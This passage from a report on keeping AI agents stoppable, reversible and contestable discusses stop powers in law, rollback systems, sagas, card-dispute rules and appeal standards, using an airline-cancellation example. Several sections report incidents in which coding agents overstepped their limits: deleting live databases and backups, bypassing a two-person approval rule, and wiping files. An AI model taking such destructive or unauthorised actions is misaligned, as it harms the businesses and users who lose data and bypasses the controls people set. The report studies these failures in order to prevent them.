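The study has other limitations, most of which Perez discusses. The database contains reported harms, so it misses many occasions when someone quietly stopped a system in time. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Their judgements of autonomy were among the least reliable. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, five needed correction. The finding that authority is usually missing depends heavily on classifying deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is the lack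 of reliable screening technology would classify many of those cases differently.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied the interaction between people and agents by sorting 695 incidents from two public databases into twelve kinds of failure. They separated "no timely intervention" from "intervention or handoff failure" because the people involved could have done different things in each case. All twelve kinds occurred at both low and high autonomy, so keeping a person closely involved did not eliminate any of them.

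Two incidents from 2025 show how people can lose the chance to stop an agent. In July, Replit's coding agent deleted a business's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it only afterwards. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, had inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. This caused an outage of about thirteen hours for a cloud service in mainland China. The service's customers had never used the agent and had no way to stop it.

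Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how a deployer sets up the agent, not only on the model. Their evidence has gaps because incident reports often leave out what the user saw or tried to do. In a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, although none revealed a new kind of failure.

### Who can order a stop?

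The law gives few people the power to halt a running AI system. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. The survey leaves out laws on particular activities, such as driving, and may be incomplete.

Only three of the seven provide a way to stop the AI system itself while it is running. The others mostly let an authority suspend a service or require a company to stop offering it. No public authority can use the stop button that the EU AI Act will require in high-risk systems, although deployers will have to suspend those systems in certain circumstances. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that this power would work in a real emergency, because no dedicated institution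 supports it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can order them to suspend it.

None of the seven fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may start again. Their deadlines are also long compared with how quickly an agent can act. EU authorities can give a company up to fifteen working days to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. California gives a provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a business that has removed a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

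## Which agent actions can be undone?

If nobody stops an agent in time, the people affected need someone to be able to undo what it did. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates an agent's internal state (its context, beliefs and accumulated information) from the state of the outside world. Whoever runs the agent can always reset its internal state by cutting its record back to an earlier point. Doing this at 14:20 would make the airline's agent forget that it had cancelled the traveller's seat, but the buyer would still have his ticket.

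Resetting only the agent or only the outside world can cause new harm. Suppose an airline's agent saves a checkpoint, pays a customer a $400 refund and then crashes. When the airline restarts it from the checkpoint, the agent has no record of the refund and may pay it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that several studies this year found such repetition in systems that did not record which outside actions they had already taken. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns of the reverse problem, that after software restores the outside world, the agent's notes may still describe it as it was before the rollback. If a passenger's booking has been reinstated but the notes still list the seat as free, the agent might offer it to somebody else.

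### Four kinds of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by whether rollback or compensation is possible:

- **No change.** The agent reads a file or looks up a flight, so there is nothing to undo.
- **Reversible.** Exact rollback is possible. If the agent creates a file, someone can delete it.
- **Compensable.** Only compensation is possible. If the agent books the wrong ticket, someone can cancel it for a fee.
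- **Irreversible.** Neither is possible, as when the agent deletes the only copy of some data.

They point out that when an agent's compensable action turns out to be wrong, someone has to bear the consequences, however capable the agent is. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it can't unsend an email. To reduce the harm from a given mistake, a deployer has to change the tools or the order of the work, for example by leaving irreversible steps until last.

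The same action can belong to different classes at different times. Cancelling the traveller's seat was reversible until 14:13 and compensable after that. If she missed her sister's wedding as a result, it became irreversible for her when the plane left. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever restores it must already have the power to write it back without help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The airline's log meets the first condition and a clerk with access to bookings meets the second, but the sale of the seat at 14:13 violates the third.

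Whether an action can be undone also depends on small technical details. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab without saving and then reopened it. In the versions they tested, Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain box, but Safari did not. All three lost text typed in a rich editor, which allows formatting. Closing a tab therefore has no single reversibility class, and an agent that closes tabs to tidy up may destroy someone's work.

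They also labelled 536 tools that agents can use and rated 115 of them irreversible, which is 21% of all the tools and 57% of the 203 that change anything. These labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and nearly all the others were more severe than the draft. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen the change or who could repair it, which can't be determined from a tool's name.

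### How a saga works

Database designers have long faced a similar problem. If any part of a short operation on one database fails, the database can discard the whole operation before anyone sees it. Booking a trip with an airline, a hotel and a railway can't work this way, because none of the three will freeze its records while the others decide. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long operation into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs each step with a compensating one.

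Each step has a compensating step. Suppose a system books a flight, then a hotel, and then fails to book a train. It runs the compensating steps for the completed bookings in reverse order, cancelling the hotel and then the flight, because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

The airline could treat its agent's cancellation as a saga of three steps:

| Step | Compensating step | At 14:05 | At 14:20 |
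|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cancel the booking | Reinstate the booking | Works | Fails, since no seat is free |
| 2. Close the ticket without a refund | Reopen the ticket | Works | Works |
| 3. Put the seat on sale | Take the seat off sale | Works | Fails, since the buyer has it |

At 14:05 the airline takes the seat off sale, reopens the ticket and reinstates the traveller's booking, in that order. If it reinstated the booking first, another customer could buy the seat before it came off sale, and two people would have the same seat.

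At 14:20 the first compensating step already fails. The sale to the new customer wasn't part of the saga, so there is no step for undoing it. Sagas don't provide isolation, the guarantee that nobody else can see or use a half-finished result, so the buyer was able to see a seat that was free only because of a mistake and buy it in good faith. The airline now needs a new kind of compensation, such as offering the buyer $300 to take a later flight or giving the traveller the next one, and either person might refuse.

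A saga also would not start its compensating steps at 14:05, because it starts them when a step fails and none of the agent's steps failed. The booking system did what the agent told it to do, so it had no error to report. A person or another check has to detect that the cancellation was wrong before the saga can help.

A saga also tends to undo too much, because it goes back to the beginning. If the agent had correctly changed the traveller's meal before it cancelled her flight, she would want to keep the new meal. Zhai and colleagues recommend returning to the point just before the first high-penalty action that conflicts with what the user now wants. They prove that this choice has the lowest penalty if penalties only grow the further back one goes. In tests with simulated tools, this method produced results about as good as starting again from scratch, while wasting 14.6 times fewer completed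 steps.

### Agent systems with an undo

Few agents have any form of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a review of 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions, calls it "the rarest capability". Five research systems show how rollback might work. They differ most in who supplies the compensating step and whether anyone looks for one before the agent acts.

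*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga to groups of agents. Before the agents book a trip, the system lists each booking with its compensating action, such as "cancel reservation with applicable fees" for a flight. It also records which bookings depend on which, so it can cancel the hotel if the flight falls through. Chang and Geng tested the system on planning problems, including rearranging airport pickups and cooking for a family dinner after a flight ran three hours late. Changing a planned pickup is much easier than undoing a real purchase, so these tests provide little evidence about recovery from actions already taken.

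STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is an agent that repairs faults in cloud computing services. It refuses any action it cannot undo, or converts the action into one it can. When the agent wants to delete a file, for instance, the software moves the file to a backup volume instead. STRATUS carries out a repair plan of at most 20 commands and keeps a stack of its changes. It then scores the severity of the service's problems, based on alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines, and compares the result with the score from before the plan. If the score is worse, it undoes the changes, starting with the latest. In one example from the paper, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. Customers who tried to use the service before the undo would still have had more trouble than if the agent had done nothing.

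*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles undoing outside the language model. The software logs every tool call. After a failure, it tries again and looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes backwards through the log and runs compensating actions. The agent's developer can specify these actions, or a tool's maker can name the action that reverses the tool's effect. If neither has done so, a language model looks for a suitable action.

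*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores how reversible each proposed action is, from 0 to 1, and blocks any that score below 0.8 before the agent can take them. An expert specifies by hand which tools reverse which others and how much is lost in the process. If the expert is fully confident that one tool compensates for another but sets the loss at 25%, the action scores 0.75 and POLAR blocks it. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

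*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a system built for agents that click through ordinary apps. When the user asks for a recovery plan, TaskVM works one out from the log. It first shows the user which steps it can't undo. A separate checker, rather than the agent, then uses new screenshots to decide whether the agent's work succeeded.

| System | Source of the compensating step | When the system looks for it | Result |
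|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | Mainly a language model | While planning | Cleaned up 1 of 3 failed group bookings, in a test by Perera and colleagues |
| STRATUS | Rules built into its tools | Before each action | Repaired 9 of 13 faults with undo, 3 of 13 without |
| RAC | Developer, toolmaker or language model | After a failure | Cleaned up 2 of 3 failed group bookings |
| POLAR | An expert, by hand | Before each action | Recovery not measured |
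| TaskVM | The log of past actions | When the user asks | Restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials |

These results aren't comparable with one another, and the numbers are very small. In the group-booking test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The researchers made the third booking fail, and the agent then had to cancel the other two. Ordinary agents never managed this, even with instructions on how to recover. When Perera and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger language model, GPT-5.4, every system, including their own, failed all three times. They also had to repair SagaLLM's published code before running it, so its result partly reflects their repairs.

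The STRATUS figures measure how often the system fixed the service, not how often its undo worked. They suggest, though, that undoing is useful for more than limiting damage. With a single attempt, the system fixed two of the 13 faults. Letting it retry from the state the last attempt had left raised the total to three, and letting it undo the failed attempt before retrying raised it to nine.

TaskVM succeeded four times out of six, while two ordinary agents succeeded zero times out of three and zero out of five, but the comparison is uneven because the ordinary agents had no restore command. In a separate study, 37 people felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM than with a chat interface, even though the agent's actions were set up to have the same results in both. Deployers should therefore not treat users' confidence in an undo button as evidence that it works.

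Caution can make an agent worse at its tasks. In simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, POLAR raised the average task score in only eight of 18 combinations of model and business. It improved the airline scores of four of the six models, but the best model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. One likely reason is that some customers want an action that is hard to reverse, and blocking it leaves their request unmet. Kang and colleagues warn that the task score doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

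The systems also differ when an action has no compensating step. STRATUS blocks the action, while RAC treats the tool as having no side effects. That assumption is reasonable for a search but dangerous for an email, and Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this may need more work. RAC's published procedure also stops the rollback and reports an error as soon as one compensating step fails. In the airline's case at 14:20, it would fail to take the seat off sale and then leave the ticket closed, even though reopening it would have worked.

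A system can also carry out far more compensating actions than necessary. Perera and colleagues gave SagaLLM a scheduling problem that permanent machine breakdowns had made impossible to solve. With no limit on its attempts, SagaLLM replanned the work ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped. In a simulation this only wastes computing time, but each cancellation of a real booking could carry a fee.

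### Messages that someone has read

Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because the readers still know what it said.

Whether a sent email can be undone depends largely on its content. If an agent tells a passenger that her flight leaves from gate 12 instead of gate 21, a quick correction solves the problem if she reads it before boarding closes. If the agent sends her another passenger's medical details, a second message can't undo the disclosure. A deployer that gives its email tool a single label will therefore be wrong about many messages. The choice of label also affects statistics. In Anthropic's data, 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible,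 and these included emails to customers.

### Other people's later work

Restoring a saved copy of a file can destroy more than the agent's mistake did. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then made a further edit standing in for a colleague's later work. In all eight tests, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit also removed the colleague's work. A more careful method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed only the agent's edit when the colleague had changed a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged for a person to resolve when both had changed the same line.

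The same problem occurred in a database. An agent created a table, and someone else later added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted that row. Because the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, an auditor who compared only those two states would have recorded a perfect recovery.

In Git, a program that keeps a history of changes to code, the agent saved a change and a colleague then saved another on top of it. The standard undo command reverses the latest change, so it undid the colleague's and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on the disk. A test of rollback therefore has to measure both whether the mistake is gone and whether everyone else's work is still there.

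The person who bought the traveller's seat is in much the same position as the colleague. If the airline simply restored its records from 14:01 on Tuesday, the traveller would have her seat back, but the buyer would arrive on Friday with a ticket for a booking that no longer existed.

### Several agents at once

STRATUS avoids many conflicts by letting only one of its agents change anything at a time. Chen and colleagues list this restriction as a limitation, and it works only inside a system that one organisation controls. An airline, for example, can make its own agents take turns, but it can't make its customers or their agents wait.

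Suppose the traveller has her own booking agent. It sees the cancellation at 14:03 and buys her a seat with another airline. At 14:05 a clerk at the first airline reinstates her original booking. Both repairs worked, but she now has to pay for two flights. SagaLLM's record of which bookings depend on which would show the conflict if it included both flights, but neither airline knows about the other's booking.

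TaskVM deals with part of the problem. When someone else has changed the same information, it shows the user the conflict and asks them to decide. This prevents it from silently overwriting the other change, but a person has to step in again. Waghmare and Sufi tested only changes made one after another, so their results don't show what happens when someone edits a file while the restore is running.

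### Backups the agent can delete

People usually undo an accidental deletion by restoring a backup. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. A blog post, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), identifies the company as the startup PocketOS and adds that the agent also deleted the backups. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's access rights don't allow it to delete the backup.

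Even an intact backup may be incomplete. In July, the model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). Antipov blames the unlimited rights the developer had given the agent. A backup also lacks any data added after it was made. If a company copies its database at midnight and an agent deletes it at three in the afternoon, the company loses fifteen hours of orders, including some that customers have already paid for.

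Backups matter more when an agent acts quickly. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a case in which Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second. At that rate, someone who stopped it after ten seconds would already have lost about 4,700 files.

Sometimes the only way to recover is to do the work again. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, destroying months of work, and that the show could not air. The risk may not be obvious from the task. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* describes an agent that was supposed to renumber pages and instead deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. The risk came from the agent's permission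 to delete files, but a deployer who considered only the task would have seen no need for a backup, because renumbering pages is easy to reverse.

These cases became news because they went badly, so we can't tell from them how often agents delete things or how often a backup solves the problem. They do show why someone should check the backup before the agent acts. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an edit counts as restorable only after the system confirms that it saved the earlier version. When the researchers made the save fail, the system treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it in all 12 tests.

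### How small risks add up

Even if irreversible actions are rare, a long task may well include one. If a share *q* of an agent's actions is irreversible and actions are independent, the chance that a task of *n* actions includes at least one irreversible action is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 0.8%, the chance is 15% for a task of 20 actions, 33% for 50 and 98% for 500.

The formula's independence assumption is strong, since irreversible actions probably cluster. If an agent carries out ten tasks of 100 actions each, and its eight irreversible actions are all emails in a single task, only one task in ten contains an irreversible action. The formula predicts more than five in ten. A deployer with complete logs can count the tasks that contain irreversible actions instead of using the formula.

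Zhai and colleagues estimate the number of compensable or irreversible actions in a task from the share of available tools in those categories. This works only if the agent uses all its tools equally often, and agents usually read far more than they delete. If 21% of an agent's tools were irreversible, as in Waghmare and Sufi's list, the method would predict at least 21 irreversible actions in a task of 100 actions. Using the 0.8% share of actions instead gives an expected number below one.

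Most irreversible actions are what the user wanted, such as sending an email. The harm comes from the ones that are mistakes. If 1% of an agent's actions are mistakes, and the rate is the same for irreversible actions, then 0.008% of all its actions are irreversible mistakes. Again assuming independence, the chance of at least one is under 1% in a task of 100 actions, but about 8% in 1,000 and 55% in 10,000.

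For a company with many customers, the total number of irreversible mistakes matters more than the chance of one in any single task. At these rates, an airline whose agent takes 100,000 actions a day would expect eight irreversible mistakes a day. The average is the same whether or not the mistakes are independent, but if they clustered, some days would be much worse. If the airline made three-quarters of the irreversible actions reversible, for example by moving deleted files to a recovery folder and holding outgoing emails for a few minutes, it could expect about two irreversible mistakes a day from the same agent, as long as someone noticed the other six in time.

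## What does an appeal provide that a rollback does not, and the reverse?

At 14:05 the airline could respond to the traveller's complaint by reinstating her booking or by asking a reviewer to find out whether she had really cancelled it. Reinstating the booking is a rollback, which restores the earlier state whether or not the cancellation was a mistake. The review is an appeal, which determines whether the cancellation was a mistake but may finish too late to restore the booking.

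The two have similar parts, so a deployer can easily mistake one for the other.

| Part of an appeal | Closest part of a rollback | How they differ in the airline's case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Action log | The log records the cancellation but stays on the airline's computers. The traveller learns of it only from a notice. |
| Reasons | Trace of the agent's steps | The trace shows that the agent read "it" as the flight. Reasons explain why the airline thinks that reading was right. |
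| Impartial reviewer | Independent checker | The checker confirms that the booking is back. The reviewer decides whether it should be. |
| Suspensive effect | Technical hold | Suspensive effect forbids the airline to resell the seat during an appeal. A hold makes the sale impossible. |
| Remedy | Rollback or compensation | Software can reinstate a booking or pay a standard refund. A reviewer can also award the cost of a wasted hotel night. |
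| Finality | Commit, after which the software keeps no way back | Finality ends the argument. Commit ends the chance of restoring the booking, whoever wins the argument. |

Suspensive effect and a hold are of little use without each other. If the airline promises not to resell disputed seats but its booking system keeps selling them, the promise fails at 14:13. If the system can hold a seat but no rule specifies when it must, the traveller depends on a clerk's goodwill.

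The records needed for a rollback also have to be kept for at least as long as people can appeal. Suppose an airline gives passengers 30 days to appeal but deletes the details of cancelled bookings after seven. A passenger who appeals on day 20 may win and still not get back her original seat, meal and fare, because nobody can look them up.

A careless rollback can damage an appeal. If the airline keeps its log in the same database as its bookings and restores the whole database to 14:01, it erases both the mistake and the evidence of it.

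### Does it matter who was right?

Suppose the traveller did ask to cancel her flight and then changed her mind. If the airline reinstates her booking at 14:05, she gets a seat she had no right to, but this costs the airline almost nothing and hurts nobody. Investigating her complaint would probably cost more than reinstating the booking.

By 14:20 somebody else has the seat, so helping her is harder, and the airline has good reason to check first whether the mistake was its own. It makes sense to reverse an action first and investigate afterwards while reversal is easy, but to establish the facts first once another person has relied on the action.

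The traveller can start an appeal, and good rules require the airline to answer it, but she can't start a rollback because only the airline can change its booking records. An appeal can also expose a fault that affects other people, whereas a clerk who reinstates one booking without reporting the error doesn't stop the agent from making it again. But a reviewer's finding helps others only if the organisation acts on it, which the Australian government failed to do with the Robodebt rulings.

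Unlike an appeal, a rollback doesn't depend on someone complaining, so it can also correct mistakes that nobody appeals. In the earlier example of 10,000 cancelled bookings, those made up about two-thirds of the total.

### How card disputes combine the two

American payment law has combined a quick reversal with a slower decision for decades. A customer who disputes a payment can usually use the money while her bank investigates, and she keeps it if she was right. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, sets out the procedure for debit cards and bank transfers in Regulation E (*§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*) and for credit cards in Regulation Z (*§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*).

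| | Debit cards and bank transfers | Credit cards |
|---|---|---|
| How to complain | By phone or in writing | In writing |
| Deadline for complaining | 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the error | The same |
| Who has the money meanwhile | The customer, if the bank needs more than 10 business days and so has to credit her account | The customer, who need not pay the disputed amount |
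| Deadline for a decision | 45 days with that credit, or 90 for debit-card purchases | Two billing cycles, and at most 90 days |
| If the bank finds no error | It explains why in writing, offers its documents and takes the credit back | It explains why in writing and can collect the amount |
| Finality | The customer can't normally raise the same error again | The bank can't take back a credit after the deadline, even if new evidence appears |

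Suppose the airline's agent charges the traveller's debit card $400 for an upgrade she never requested, and she tells her bank on Monday 1 June. The bank must either reach a decision or credit her account by 15 June, although it may hold back up to $50 if it reasonably believes the charge was unauthorised. If it credits her account, it has until 30 August to finish investigating. If it then decides against her and takes the money back, it must notify her of the date and amount. For five business days after that notice, it must honour cheques and regular payments that the credit would have covered, without charging her for an overdraft.

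She doesn't have to prove that she never agreed to the upgrade. Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, explains that the bank has to show that a disputed transfer was authorised, and can't wait to investigate until she has complained to the merchant or gone to the police. However, Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that examiners have found some banks giving the temporary credit late or not at all.

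Whether the merchant finally pays is a separate dispute between the customer's bank and the merchant's bank, under the card network's rules, and the customer doesn't have to wait for it to end. Visa (2016) introduced automated first decisions for disputes about fraud and authorisation. According to Chargebacks911's *Visa Chargeback Time Limits*, the merchant's bank then has 30 days to object, and if the banks can't settle the dispute, it goes to arbitration.

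This works largely because money is easy to return in both directions. Any $400 can replace the $400 that was lost, and a bank that credits the wrong person can usually debit her account later. An airline can't give the traveller Friday's last seat provisionally and take it back after a 90-day review, because the flight will have left.

In her actual case, a card dispute would at most get her fare back, but not the seat or the extra cost of a last-minute replacement. If she had paid by credit card, she could argue that the airline had not delivered the flight "as agreed". The airline would reply that she had cancelled a non-refundable ticket. Quavo's *Cancelled Merchandise or Services 13.7*, a summary of a Visa rule, indicates that a customer who cancels generally has a claim only if the merchant failed to disclose or apply its cancellation policy. The bank would have to decide what she meant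 by "it", just as the airline's reviewer would.

Her position would be weaker with a debit card, because Regulation E's list of errors doesn't include services that were never provided. She would have to rely on Visa's rules, which allow disputes over services not received up to 120 days after the expected date, but no more than 540 days after the transaction.

### When the customer's own agent gets it wrong

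The law is less clear if the traveller's own booking agent buys the wrong flight. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were making live purchases from independent merchants in Europe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that dissatisfied customers will seek chargebacks, in which the bank reverses a card payment.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) argues that if a debit card customer gave an agent her payment credentials, the law presumes that she authorised its payments, even those that went beyond her instructions. On this reading, the bank's duty to prove authorisation would hardly help her, since the bank could point out that she gave the agent her card. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) considers it uncertain how existing protections apply to agents.

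She has slightly more recourse with a credit card, because she can dispute a charge for a service that neither she nor her "designee" accepted. But if the agent counts as her designee, the airline could argue that the agent accepted the flight for her.

FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* predicts that the card networks may settle such questions before the courts do. According to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for what an agent payment provider does and add no special way to dispute it, though Chargeflow acknowledges that the existing dispute procedures still apply. Chargeflow sells merchants help with chargebacks, so it has an interest in how merchants read the rule.

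### A draft standard for attaching an appeal to an action

Card statements include instructions for disputing a charge, but most agent actions come with nothing similar. *Contestability Bindings for Authorized Agent Actions* (Pinto, 2026) proposes a technical format for providing such instructions. It is an internet draft, a working paper circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Pinto, an independent researcher, published it on 29 August 2026. The draft has no official standing and expires on 2 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

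In Pinto's example, a platform authorises an agent to suspend Alice's account. The platform can prove that it gave permission and that the agent acted within it. Alice cannot learn from either proof where to object, how long she has, or whether the platform changed the appeal rules after suspending her.

Under the proposal, the platform would attach a signed record to the agent's permission before the agent acts. The record contains:

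- the exact action and permission it covers
- the forum that will receive a challenge, with its address and procedure
- the policy on who may file
- the time allowed and the event that starts the clock
- what filing does to the action, if anything
- the policy for choosing the forum, with signatures from anyone who took part
- the ways in which an affected person can obtain the record

The record includes a digital fingerprint of each policy, so anyone can tell if it is later replaced. For an action like Alice's suspension, a platform that claims to give affected people access has to provide at least one route that works without the suspended account. Otherwise she might need that account to find out how to challenge the suspension.

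Filing a challenge can have one of three effects. With "none", the action goes ahead anyway. With "hold before execution", a timely challenge stops the action. With "fence after execution", the action has already happened, but a challenge blocks the next step that would make it final. The fence suits the airline because the cancellation takes effect at 14:02 and the resale makes it final at 14:13.

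Suppose the traveller files at 14:06 and the forum acknowledges her challenge at 14:08. Pinto's sample record allows 30 seconds after acknowledgement to apply the fence, so the booking system would have to block the resale by 14:08:30. The forum would only need to have accepted the filing by then, not decided anything, and software could accept it on a Sunday night.

If the filing and a sale arrived almost together, comparing two computers' clocks would not be reliable enough, so the booking system would need its own way of determining which came first. Pinto also requires the operator of the system that would apply the hold or fence to agree in a separate signed statement before the action. Without that statement, nobody may describe the action as automatically held.

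A fence would keep the traveller's seat available until someone decided whether she should have it, but it would not itself give the seat back. Pinto distinguishes this from a remedy.

The company that authorises the action can name the forum, even one it runs itself. Software that checks the record reports whether the company chose the forum alone, several parties agreed on it, or a trusted outside body was involved. It never reports that a forum is independent, because signatures can't establish that. For example, an airline could hold three signing keys and sign as airline, forum and selector.

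So far Pinto has tested only a basic version, in which filing an appeal has no effect on the action, the company alone chooses the forum, and the clock starts when the agent acts, even if the affected person hears about it weeks later. Under this version, the traveller would know where to complain, but the airline could resell her seat in the meantime. Programs written in two languages gave the same results on the test cases, but an AI tool helped write one of them and Pinto controlled the evaluation. Nobody has yet shown that the hold or the fence works in a real booking system.

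### Does easy reversal harm other people?

People rely on actions that look finished. The man who bought the seat at 14:13 may have booked a hotel at 14:20, and tickets would be worth little if the airline could take them away whenever someone complained. Traders have the same worry about stock exchanges cancelling mistaken trades.

Easy reversal also invites false claims. Merchants complain of "friendly fraud", in which customers dispute purchases they really made. Honest complaints can also lead to double refunds. Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* describes a rise from March 2020 in cases where both a travel agent and the travel provider refunded the same customer. Visa responded by making banks wait 30 days after a cancellation before disputing a travel agent's charge. That prevents some double refunds but makes everyone who is owed money wait a month longer.

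Pinto warns that automatic holds create a further risk, because easily filed challenges could block expensive or urgent actions. For example, someone could challenge 200 cancellations an hour before departure and cause the plane to leave half empty.

Deadlines are the usual protection for people who have relied on an action. A sixty-day deadline may be reasonable for a card charge, but it doesn't protect the man who bought the cancelled seat, because he began to rely on his ticket within minutes. A short hold protects him better. If the airline waits an hour before reselling a cancelled seat, most disputes will arise before anyone has bought it. Reliance is therefore a good argument against late reversals and also a reason to use early holds.

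Deposits can discourage weak claims. Suppose a passenger would gain $400 by winning and lose a $25 deposit by failing. With a 5% chance of winning, her expected gain is $20 and her expected loss is $23.75, so filing isn't worth it. With an 80% chance, her expected gain is $320 and her expected loss is $5. But people often don't know their chances, and some don't have $25 to spare. By contrast, under the CFPB's commentary on Regulation E, banks may not charge for the error-resolution process when there was an error, and should avoid charges that might deter honest complaints even when there was none.

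Other measures put the burden on institutions. Visa lets merchants share evidence with banks to prevent unjustified disputes. Chargebacks911's *Visa Chargeback Rules* describes a $5 fee that American card issuers pay for each dispute above a threshold when their dispute rate exceeds 150% of the regional average. Customers don't pay this fee, but it could tempt a bank to reject valid claims. As a simpler safeguard, Regulation Z lets the card issuer deduct the disputed amount from the customer's credit limit while it investigates, so that she can't borrow the same money again.

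A deployer can also reserve automatic holds for cases where they are likely to do more good than harm. Let *p* be the chance that a complaint is justified, *L* the loss that a hold prevents if it is, and *C* the cost of the hold if it isn't. The hold is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). If losing the seat would cost the traveller $600 and holding it unnecessarily would cost the airline $50, a hold makes sense even if only one complaint in twelve is justified. Two hours before departure, when a held seat may well fly empty at a cost of $300, at least a third of complaints would have to be justified. For a wrong meal choice, *L* is so small that the airline may as well correct the mistake later.

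The same calculation shows when an appeal should not pause an action. Suppose a bank's agent freezes an account because a thief seems to be emptying it. If an appeal automatically lifted the freeze, the thief could file one and take the rest of the money. Lifting the freeze would be harder to reverse than the freeze itself, so the freeze should stay while a person reviews the case quickly. Pinto likewise recommends choosing a fence or no automatic effect where holding an action would endanger safety or keep a service from working.

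## Can people who did not choose the agent contest what it did?

Many people affected by an agent's action have no equivalent of the statement, account and bank that let a card customer dispute a charge. Suppose a woman books flights for herself and her brother, then tells her booking agent to "drop the extras", and it cancels his return seat. The airline emails the confirmation to the address on the booking, which is hers, and the agent files it. Her brother has no account, no log and no reason to suspect a change. He finds out at the airport, where the staff see a valid request from the person who made the booking.

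*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts people like the brother as affected, along with anyone who receives an agent's email or reads its posts. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system. That may help the person who gets the email, but it doesn't help the brother, because he never interacted with the agent.

### An audit of 63 public documents

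Shi and DiFranzo's audit measured how much an outsider can learn about such systems from public documents. They chose 63 documents released since 2020, of which 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They started from known works and searched academic databases and official sites. Each document had to describe a system that could do more than produce a single text reply, identify at least one mechanism connecting the model to its tools, and give enough detail to judge at least two functions. They read the 15 most promising of 917 more records from a later search but added none.

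One coder then judged whether each function was clearly present, partly described, unclear or absent. The rules were fairly strict:

- A demonstration of the final output did not count as a trace.
- A checkpoint had to come before a consequential action, so a general promise of a "human in the loop" was only partial.
- Asking the same model again did not automatically count as an independent check.
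- Trying a failed task again did not count as recovery.
- A feedback form did not count as contestability unless the document described a route to review.

| Function | Clearly present | Partial | Unclear | Absent | Clearly present in research papers (of 46) | In other sources (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 29 | 11 |
| Traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 | 28 | 9 |
| Checkpoints | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
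| Independent checking | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

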